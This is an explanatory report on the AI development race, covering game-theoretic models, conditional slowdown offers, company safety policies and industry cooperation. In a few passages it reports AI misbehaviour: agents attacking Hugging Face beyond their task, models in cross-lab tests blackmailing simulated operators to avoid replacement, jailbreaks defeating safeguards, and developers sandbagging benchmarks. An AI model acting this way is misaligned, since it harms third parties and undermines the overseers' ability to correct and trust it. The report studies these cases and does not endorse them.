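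This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that information about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses its precautions once, so it can use the information only to judge how much risk it needs to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting, and a firm has less reason to speed up if it expects its rival to notice. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay before rivals notice. Perhaps they should tell the other members when a company has broken the agreed pace, without saying how capable its models are.

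Faster news does not always help, but long delays can be dangerous. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that can stop only permanently and that create danger by developing AI rather than by having it. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes, even though they would have stopped in time if each could see what the other was doing.

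In the same paper's model, each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they can stop at the same moment, but the faster news travels, the more each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In one example, each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop at all. They can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, and one can safely stop first if it takes less than about 0.56. At delays in between, they always race. Such a small chance of a willing partner can be enough because the hazard in the example is very high.

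### How beliefs about danger decide the game

A rival might refuse to stop because it thinks the danger is small. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know the hazard, but real developers disagree about it. Suppose a cautious developer puts it at 0.05 and an accelerationist developer puts it at 0.01. Even with the same technology, customers and evidence, the cautious developer believes it is in the bottom row of the example's table, while the accelerationist believes it is in the top row.

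Both therefore race, as they do when a developer with assurance-game payoffs meets one with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. Better inspection would not change this, because the accelerationist developer would reject even a perfectly enforced agreement. It expects a payoff of 13.3 if both pace and 16.7 if both race. This is a harder problem than the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would willingly sign a contract that bound them both.

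If evidence moved the accelerationist developer's estimate from 0.01 to 0.03, it would want an agreement, and would keep one as long as it expected to be caught breaking it. At 0.05, it would hold back without being forced if it were confident enough that its rival was holding back too. A convincing demonstration of danger could therefore do more for a coalition than a better contract, but it would have to be public. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that share the same view of the risks. It concludes that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the dangers, meaning that each knows about them and knows that the other does too.

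Developers may also agree about the probability of a catastrophe but disagree about how bad it would be compared with winning. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if a catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). Above that threshold, racing while a rival holds back is no longer attractive. The threshold is 10% if *k* is 9, and 1% if *k* is 99. Amodei and Musk have both given estimates of 10% or more. By those estimates, each should prefer to hold back if a rival does too, provided that he considers catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

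Rivals may not hold back voluntarily. One reader of the essay pointed out that fast progress could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Someone who values winning that highly would hold back only if they thought catastrophe was much more likely.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds similar regions for two states deciding whether to race for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the states are equally capable, small differences in capability matter a lot, and the loser gets nothing. According to the paper's formulas, both states race if they think losing control of AI would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Both pause if they think it would be more than about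 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, the result depends on trust. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races to overtake it. Similarly, a leading company's restraint can encourage the company in second place to race.

Surprisingly, confidence in safety research can favor pacing over racing. An accelerationist developer may think researchers will solve most safety problems quickly. If it puts *g* at 0.9 in the earlier example, pacing together is worth 18.2, more than the 16.7 from racing together, even at its own low hazard estimate of 0.01. Such a developer should expect to lose little by waiting for the research. To prefer racing, it must think the hazard is even lower or that the research doesn't need the extra time.

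### The case that racing is against everyone's interest

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that countries misjudge which game they are in. Supporters of racing believe that the first country to control AGI could dominate all the others, and that rivals will therefore race whatever happens. The paper starts with the payoffs that view implies and revises them in three steps.

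| Payoffs | Both hold back | Both race | Races alone | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of supporters of racing | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The first revision is based on the claim that a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including some that well-behaved AI would not prevent. For example, better AI surveillance could reveal the positions of nuclear submarines, and a country afraid of losing its weapons might use them early. Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make racing acceptable. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a country that won't stop when a model fails them. If development goes twice as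 fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives.

The second revision lowers the value of winning. Domination might require a very large lead, and a rival could narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. AI that improved itself very quickly might produce a large enough lead, but would also make the winner more likely to lose control.

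The third revision raises the value of mutual restraint, because countries that cooperate can share safety research, prevent misuse and lower the risk of war. The result is an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude that states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence offered a decisive military advantage, racing for it would be extremely dangerous even for the winner.

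The conclusion depends more on the third revision than the argument suggests. After the second, holding back is as good as racing only if a country is completely certain that its rival will hold back. The final payoffs lower the required confidence to one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of the numbers, but the order also changes at the last step. They leave open how likely countries are to cooperate on the scale required, and they admit that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. The argument shows that cooperation would be worth having, which many supporters of racing already accept, but it is less persuasive in showing that a country could safely start holding back today.

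Supporters of racing can also reply that most of the danger exists as soon as one country races, so the other might as well try to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes a race more likely by starting one. In 2025 they could point out that governments were investing little in frontier AI and that researchers still moved freely between countries. That was better evidence about governments than about companies, which were already committing to enormous purchases of computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, though they suggest that extinction may be so much worse than domination by a rival that their payoffs understate the case against racing.

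The argument needs some changes to apply to companies. A company that loses the race faces bankruptcy rather than conquest, so it has less to fear from holding back alone. Any benefit it gets from lower nuclear tension also goes to other companies. The point about safety research applies best, since testing gives little protection to a company under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails a test.

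### What two-firm models leave out

Restraint is usually harder among ten companies than between two. As in Gan's model, each company bears only part of the harm it causes. Dasdan (2026) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that this part shrinks as the number of companies grows, while the gain from racing may stay the same. Dasdan thinks AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and rates its coordination problem as more severe than those of climate change or nuclear weapons. The rating is a rule of thumb, and AI development is a prisoner's dilemma only if each company gains from racing whatever the others do, which is disputed.

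In *Racing to Ruin*, the result that two companies stop in time extends to any number of companies if each can immediately see when another stops. The last company still developing would choose to stop. The second-to-last can foresee this, so it would stop too, and the same reasoning works back to the first. The argument fails if even one company expects to keep going.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that the danger depends only on the most capable model. A third company racing at the frontier would then expose everyone to the full hazard, even if the other two paced themselves perfectly, while a company further behind would add no danger. That last claim is hard to believe after FAR.AI broke the safeguards on Google's and SpaceXAI's models so cheaply. A coalition of leading companies might hold together and still leave much of the risk of misuse in place.

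In the model, the safety line rises at the same rate, *g*, whatever the firms do. But companies that slowed down could give safety researchers more computing power, which would raise *g* and make pacing easier to sustain. If those researchers need new frontier models to make progress, as Anthropic has argued, a slowdown would instead lower *g* and weaken the case for slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' lost future profits as the harm from a disaster. Firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would hold back at lower levels of danger.

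Finally, the people who shape a company's decisions may have different interests. Roussel and his co-authors note that a government's long-term interest can give way to the next election, and a developer's to the next funding round. A chief executive may sincerely see an assurance game while investors who could replace the executive see a prisoner's dilemma. A rival deciding whether to trust the company has to guess whether the executive or the investors will be making the decisions in a year.

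## Offers to slow down if rivals do the same

A developer that would slow down if its rivals did, but can't tell whether they will, can publicly make a conditional commitment. This is a promise that binds only if rivals do the same, or that lapses if they don't. It protects the developer from holding back alone, the worst outcome in both of the earlier games. In 2026 Anthropic made such an offer, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had policies that tied some of their precautions to what competitors did.

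### How a conditional commitment works

A complete commitment has four parts. A trigger brings it into force, for example when three named rivals sign the same terms. The act is what the developer promises to do, such as training no model with more than a stated amount of computing power. Someone has to judge whether the trigger has occurred and whether the others are keeping their word. Finally, an exit sets a date or event that ends the developer's obligation.

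A promise to slow down if the others do specifies almost none of this. Two developers could both make it sincerely and continue at full speed, each correctly saying that the other hasn't slowed down yet.

A small change in one developer's willingness to slow down can determine whether any of them do. Suppose each of six developers will slow down once a certain number of the others have, and the six numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first slows down alone, the second follows, and eventually all six slow down. If the first developer's number is 1 instead of 0, none of them slows down, even though the other five are as willing as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this reasoning in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots while an almost identical crowd does not.

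The chain also runs backwards. If all six are holding back and the first developer changes its mind, the one that needed five others to hold back sees only four and stops holding back too. The one that needed four then sees only three, and so on until all six are racing.

Diplomats commonly keep countries from waiting for one another by making every promise take effect at once. The Paris climate agreement came into force only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined, so no country had to go first. An agreement can also survive some defections if it requires less than full participation. If each of the six developers requires only three of the other five to slow down, the group survives two defections and breaks up at the third. But after two defections, the remaining four would be slowing down while two rivals race. As in Fudenberg and Koh's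 model, even one defector at the frontier could leave everyone exposed to the full danger.

### Clauses about rivals in company policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have written rivals into their policies in three quite different ways:

| Policy | Trigger | What the company does | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first | Stops competing and helps the rival | OpenAI |
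| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026 version) | Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Delays development | Anthropic |

Under its charter, OpenAI would make the largest concession, while the rival would only have to be careful and ahead. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" such a project, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI was then a small non-profit, with no investors to repay and none of its later $1.4 trillion in computing commitments. When Anthropic's models took the lead in 2026, OpenAI responded with GPT-6 Astra. That didn't break the charter,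 since a company can sell the best current model without being two years from AGI. But OpenAI decides both how close a rival is to AGI and whether it shares OpenAI's values, so it can nearly always find a reason to keep competing.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, instead allows the company to relax its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a system with dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that if criminals can already get help from one model, refusing them the same help from another prevents little harm.

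In FAR.AI's tests, Google's and SpaceXAI's safeguards took so little to defeat that OpenAI could perhaps have argued that the clause applied. OpenAI's own safeguards held, so it had evidently not lowered them to anywhere near that level. The danger is greater if many developers adopt such a clause, because each then only has to be slightly more careful than the least careful company. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent that, but it depends on OpenAI's own estimate, which it would make while losing customers to a less careful rival.

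In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic made an unconditional promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. A footnote in the October 2024 version weakened that promise by saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since doing so would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

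The February 2026 version went much further. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and moved the strictest measures into the recommendations. Anthropic kept a promise to delay development, but only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

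Under the new promise, Anthropic may resume once it loses its lead. A company three months ahead can therefore delay for only about three months before a rival catches up. This is much like the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. The promise is weakest when the race is closest. For example, Anthropic could have cited OpenAI's claim that Astra was ahead as a reason not to delay.

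Kaplan's argument is still partly persuasive. Had Anthropic stopped alone under the old policy, the developers with the weakest safeguards might have set the pace for everyone else. A company may also be more likely to keep a modest promise than one that could ruin the company. But Anthropic made the stricter promise when keeping it required little sacrifice, and withdrew it as the models became dangerous. Its rivals will presumably remember that when Anthropic offers them a new promise.

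### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The Responsible Scaling Policy also contains a threshold for when AI greatly speeds up AI development. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes such an acceleration or expects one. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 the day before and priced its shares eight days later.

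*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. The delay came less than three weeks after the announcement about the threshold, though the threshold may not have been the reason for it.

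The delay was unilateral, since it did not depend on rivals doing the same. In Gan's model, a developer that falls a month behind two others loses about 2.75% of its expected value. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so that loss would be about $41 billion. The real cost is probably much lower, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and use the idle chips to serve customers. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish a delay for safety from one caused by late chips or unfinished software, unless the evaluators working inside the company confirmed the reason.

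On the same day, in the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei proposed a law with five elements, two of which concern speed: a limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader requirement to pace frontier development. He described Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards following such a law voluntarily, and said the company hoped to formalise this commitment over time. OpenAI also called for guardrails, according to Lotz.

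### Anthropic's offer in June

The clearest conditional offer of the year came on 4 June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that AI was already doing much of the work of developing AI. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. Anthropic also has a standard test of how much a model can speed up a small training program. Its best model averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview had reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

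Claude was still much worse at choosing what to work on. Favaro and Clark found that when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. People therefore still played an important part in the research, but Favaro and Clark thought this could change before governments were ready.

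They wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They said that if there were systems for verifying a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

The offer depends on someone building the means of verification and on rivals then acting. Neither condition held in June. Even if both were met, Anthropic only "expects" that it would follow. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but their offer specified none of these. They also thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. If "other developers" includes every Chinese company near the frontier, any one of them can keep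 the offer from taking effect.

They rejected a pause by one company because it would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion that was missing. Anthropic instead promised to research verification and to bring together policymakers, researchers and other AI companies over the following months. The launch of Fable 5 five days later was consistent with the offer, since nobody had met the conditions, but it showed that the offer did not mean Anthropic was about to slow down.

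An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, still took the offer seriously, emphasising that a market leader had publicly said it was prepared to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors verifiably did the same. The offer goes further than a general wish for caution, and rivals can quote it back to Anthropic if they ever meet the conditions.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

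The employees' statement of 28 July said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and called for an international effort to develop them, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It made no promise to slow down, conditional or otherwise. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

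The signatories were unusually senior. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four of his co-founders, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety and alignment also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

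The signatories had different reasons for signing, and some had more doubts than others. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people had to coordinate to survive it.

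A short statement that asks only for tools can win support from people who would disagree about when to use them. It can also help with the problem of waiting. Each signatory at OpenAI learned that senior people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta shared the worry, and that those people now knew the same about OpenAI. This common knowledge can make each side think the other is more likely to hold back, which is what matters in the assurance game. But employees cannot commit their companies. The endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened the statement somewhat, but they committed the companies only to the view that the government should help.

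OpenAI had already stopped some work by then. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training, and he described the attack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI also told Nolan's magazine that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved. It took both steps without waiting for a rival, after an accident it had caused.

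### The lawmakers' call for a verified pact

On 3 September, five state legislators called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The developers would negotiate the terms together, and third parties would verify compliance. The legislators were the main sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but didn't regard the pact as a replacement for legislation.

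Their proposal contains more of the four parts than Anthropic's offer. It needs no trigger, because it would start at once, and outsiders would be the judges. It has a rough exit, since the developers would cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race. But safety and capability have no common unit, so someone would have to decide what "surpassed" means. The legislators also left the hardest part, how much slower to go, to the negotiations.

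As sponsors of existing laws, they could have threatened the developers more credibly than most critics could, for example by promising stricter bills if the developers failed to agree by a certain date. They made no such threat in the statement, so the pact would have had to rely on the developers' own reasons for keeping it.

California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* notes that the call came as OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, which was rated "critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI went ahead with the launch. The closest thing to a joint response was the White House accord at the end of the month, which does not limit the speed of AI development.

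### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published nine days after the legislators' statement, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

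Amodei's plan has three steps, and only the first commits Anthropic to act alone, by giving outside evaluators access to its work. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law is an obstacle. The third extends coordination to authoritarian governments. He wrote that developers need not take the steps strictly in order. But he presented pacing as a coordinated effort that would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

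Altman replied within hours. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks, and that Altman promised to share more soon. Altman later said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Hassabis also endorsed the essay.

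Going first had a small success in the exchange over evaluators. Anthropic made its promise without requiring any other developer to do the same, and this led OpenAI to make one within a day. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. The leaders of Google and SpaceXAI made no such immediate promise in their replies, but both companies signed the accord, which Amodei says advocated similar steps across the industry.

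Nothing comparable happened with speed. In an interview that month, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, Amodei called the technology's growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", where "we" meant the industry. In the essay, he had committed Anthropic itself to more safety research and to the evaluators, and the company released its next models eight weeks later. The delay to pre-training became public only at the end of November.

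Anthropic also left pacing out of a draft federal bill that it gave to a few congressional offices. After the draft leaked in October, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that ideas such as those in the essay were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered such a bill as late as September. Cimino's explanation is plausible, since Anthropic had been promoting the ideas in the draft for months before the essay. Still, those offices had a text from Anthropic with no limit on speed while its chief executive was publicly calling for one. Amodei's November proposals corrected this, at least in outline.

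### What the offers cost

Sceptics can point out that nobody had to give up anything when the offers appeared. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, argues that Musk gave up nothing with his three words, and notes that he had also backed a pause in 2023. President Trump rejected pacing, and on 14 September he called the premise behind it a "sick conspiracy". Three days later, Grech wrote that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position since. That criticism is fair to Musk but less fair to Altman, because OpenAI spoke publicly about the planned standards body the day after Trump's attack.

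Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A company that attaches a condition only the government can meet does get credit for its offer and an excuse for not acting on it. Sceptics can also point to Amodei's November essay, which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" less than six months after Anthropic had said it expected to pause if others did. Anthropic still offers to slow down, but the pause it promised in June now looks doubtful.

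However, the offers did carry some legal and political risk. Six days after the essay, the companies faced an antitrust suit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei also provoked a president whose administration had already tried to exclude Anthropic from government work and forced it to withdraw two models. These risks suggest that he wanted more than good publicity.

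An insincere offer can be expensive if rivals might accept it. The accelerationist developer in the earlier example expects 16.7 years' worth of current profit if everyone races and 13.3 if everyone holds back, so it would lose 3.4 if rivals accepted its offer and inspectors enforced the deal. If it puts the chance of that at 5%, the offer costs it 0.17 on average, or about 1% of what it expects from racing, which is a small price for a better reputation. If reliable inspection raised the chance to 50%, the expected cost would be 1.7, or about 10%, and the developer would have a good reason not to make the offer.

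The 2026 offers are weak evidence of what each company would do under a real agreement, because no one could yet have enforced them. Unconditional actions are better evidence. By that measure, Anthropic has done the most, with its evaluators and its delay to pre-training, although it kept releasing models throughout the autumn. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack and paused Astra for about a month before launch, both times because its own models had alarmed it. Musk and Hassabis supported pacing in September, but neither announced a slowdown at his own company in his reply.

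A rival that doubts Anthropic could test the June offer by publishing its own terms, to take effect once Anthropic and Google had signed. The terms would include a limit on training, a named judge and an end date. The rival would risk little, because it could keep racing until both companies signed. Anthropic would have to respond by signing, proposing better terms or explaining why it no longer expected to slow down.

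## Industry bodies and shared safety work

None of the offers to slow down has led to a joint limit on pace, but rival developers have cooperated on safety in other ways since 2023. They exchange warnings through an industry group, and two of them have tested each other's models and jointly announced a dangerous discovery. Three companies are now planning a standards body that would write common safety rules and might test or audit against them.

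### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry group, in July 2023, within days of making voluntary safety promises at the White House, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. To join, a company originally had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint projects, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. The Forum decides what counts as a frontier model.

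Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work consists of technical papers, including guidance on how to set danger thresholds in safety frameworks, report tests for biological risks, and find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The papers make it easier for companies to compare results, but members don't have to follow them. The Forum also helped create a fund, worth more than $10 million at its launch, that pays outside researchers to study AI safety.

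In March 2025 all the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information about dangers. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, and threats, such as the methods of a particular group of attackers. Members can also warn each other about "capabilities of concern", which the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* defines as those that could cause large-scale harm to society, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon. If one company finds a jailbreak that probably works on its rivals' models too, it can tell them before attackers find it.

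These exchanges have to be private, because a public description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. As a result, outsiders can't tell how often members use the channel or whether a warning has ever delayed a release. Sharing is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still sees obstacles to it. Its issue brief called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

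A larger weakness is that the Forum can do little about a careless developer. SpaceXAI, which got an F in the AI Safety Index, was not a member and so did not sign the 2025 agreement. No Chinese developer was a member either. Membership also doesn't prevent accidents. OpenAI had been a member for three years when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

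In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other access through its public API but switched off some of the outer safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

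Anthropic mostly tested the models in invented situations, looking for flattery, cooperation with criminals, attempts to avoid being shut down, and sabotage of human oversight. It reported that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and often gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make drugs or plan terrorist attacks. Every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operators to avoid being replaced, if the scenario gave it a strong enough reason and an easy opportunity.

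OpenAI tested whether Claude followed instructions in the right order of priority and resisted jailbreaks, and whether it made up facts or schemed against users. Claude was good at protecting confidential instructions but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one test of factual knowledge, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered many more but also got more wrong.

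Each company thus published evidence that a competitor's product was better than its own in some respects, which companies rarely do voluntarily. The exercise also had a technical benefit, because a rival's tests are less likely to have influenced a model's training. A developer that uses the same tests during and after development may end up with a model that is good at those tests and little else.

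The models were already on sale, however, so neither company had to reveal what it was building next or delay a release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 three weeks before the results appeared. Shortly before publication, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, but said it would keep access open for safety testing. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the exercise. If so, rivals can continue some limited cooperation during a business dispute.

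### The joint statement on cryptography

The two companies went further on 5 December 2026, when their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Each company also brought forward its own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

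Unlike the cross-testing, this involved work that neither company had released. By withholding it, each gave up the chance to publish first and take credit for a historic result. If either had published, attackers might have been able to use the method before banks and websites had replaced the vulnerable algorithms.

The statement also benefited both companies. It advertised the power of their unreleased models, and both companies depend on the internet, so they would lose by making it less secure. Their silence about the weaknesses does not offer lasting protection. If two developers found them independently, a third may soon find them too, and it now knows there is something to look for.

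### Why these are easier than a limit on pace

Sharing warnings works well between rivals because they do it repeatedly and the stakes are small each time. Suppose two developers can each send the other one useful warning a month. The sender loses 1 point in secrecy and the receiver gains 5, so if both share, each gains 4 points a month. A developer that stops sharing gains 1 extra point in the first month, but if its rival then stops too, the developer misses out on 4 points in every later month. The threat to stop cooperating is much weaker against a developer that secretly breaks a limit on pace, because that developer may gain a lead its rival never makes up.

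Developers also need less trust to share warnings than to slow down together. A company can test a reported jailbreak on its own model the same day, but it can't see how fast a rival is training. Two companies can also start sharing warnings without the rest of the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI learned useful things from their tests even though Google, Meta and SpaceXAI took no part. But if only two developers slow down, the others can overtake them.

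These forms of cooperation also suit accelerationist developers. A company that thinks the danger is small and wants to release models quickly still loses customers if criminals use a known jailbreak on its products. The record since 2023 is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate when it benefits each of them, but weak evidence that they would accept a limit that costs them sales. This cooperation may still make such a limit easier to agree on later, because it gives the companies common tests and staff who know each other.

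### Demis Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a much stronger organisation than the Forum. The United States would set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of its funding, since it would need to hire excellent researchers and buy a lot of computing power.

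The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were open. Developers would voluntarily hand over these models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception. At first, developers would help write the tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so companies couldn't train their models to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

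Defining the frontier by test scores would cover a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, which Anthropic's thresholds for computing power and money could miss. But a developer that wanted to avoid the rules could train its model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks. Hassabis expects developers to want to qualify, because being called a frontier lab would bring prestige. That is probably true of a company looking for investors, but less so of one that wants to release a model quickly or publish its weights.

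Hassabis also wrote that the body could tighten its rules if the danger grew, "including coordinating a slowdown in development". Conditional offers to slow down usually lack anyone to decide whether the conditions have been met, and an organisation that already tested every leading model would be well placed to do so.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board and hoped the body could start work before the end of the year. The government's treatment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had made the idea more attractive. Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' return without an established procedure. A company that fears a sudden ban has good reason to want predictable tests, even if it thinks the danger is exaggerated.

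The plan drew support from people who otherwise agreed on little. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, while Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation. But Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, said the plan needed independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear route from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis had written only that formalisation "could quickly follow".

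### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

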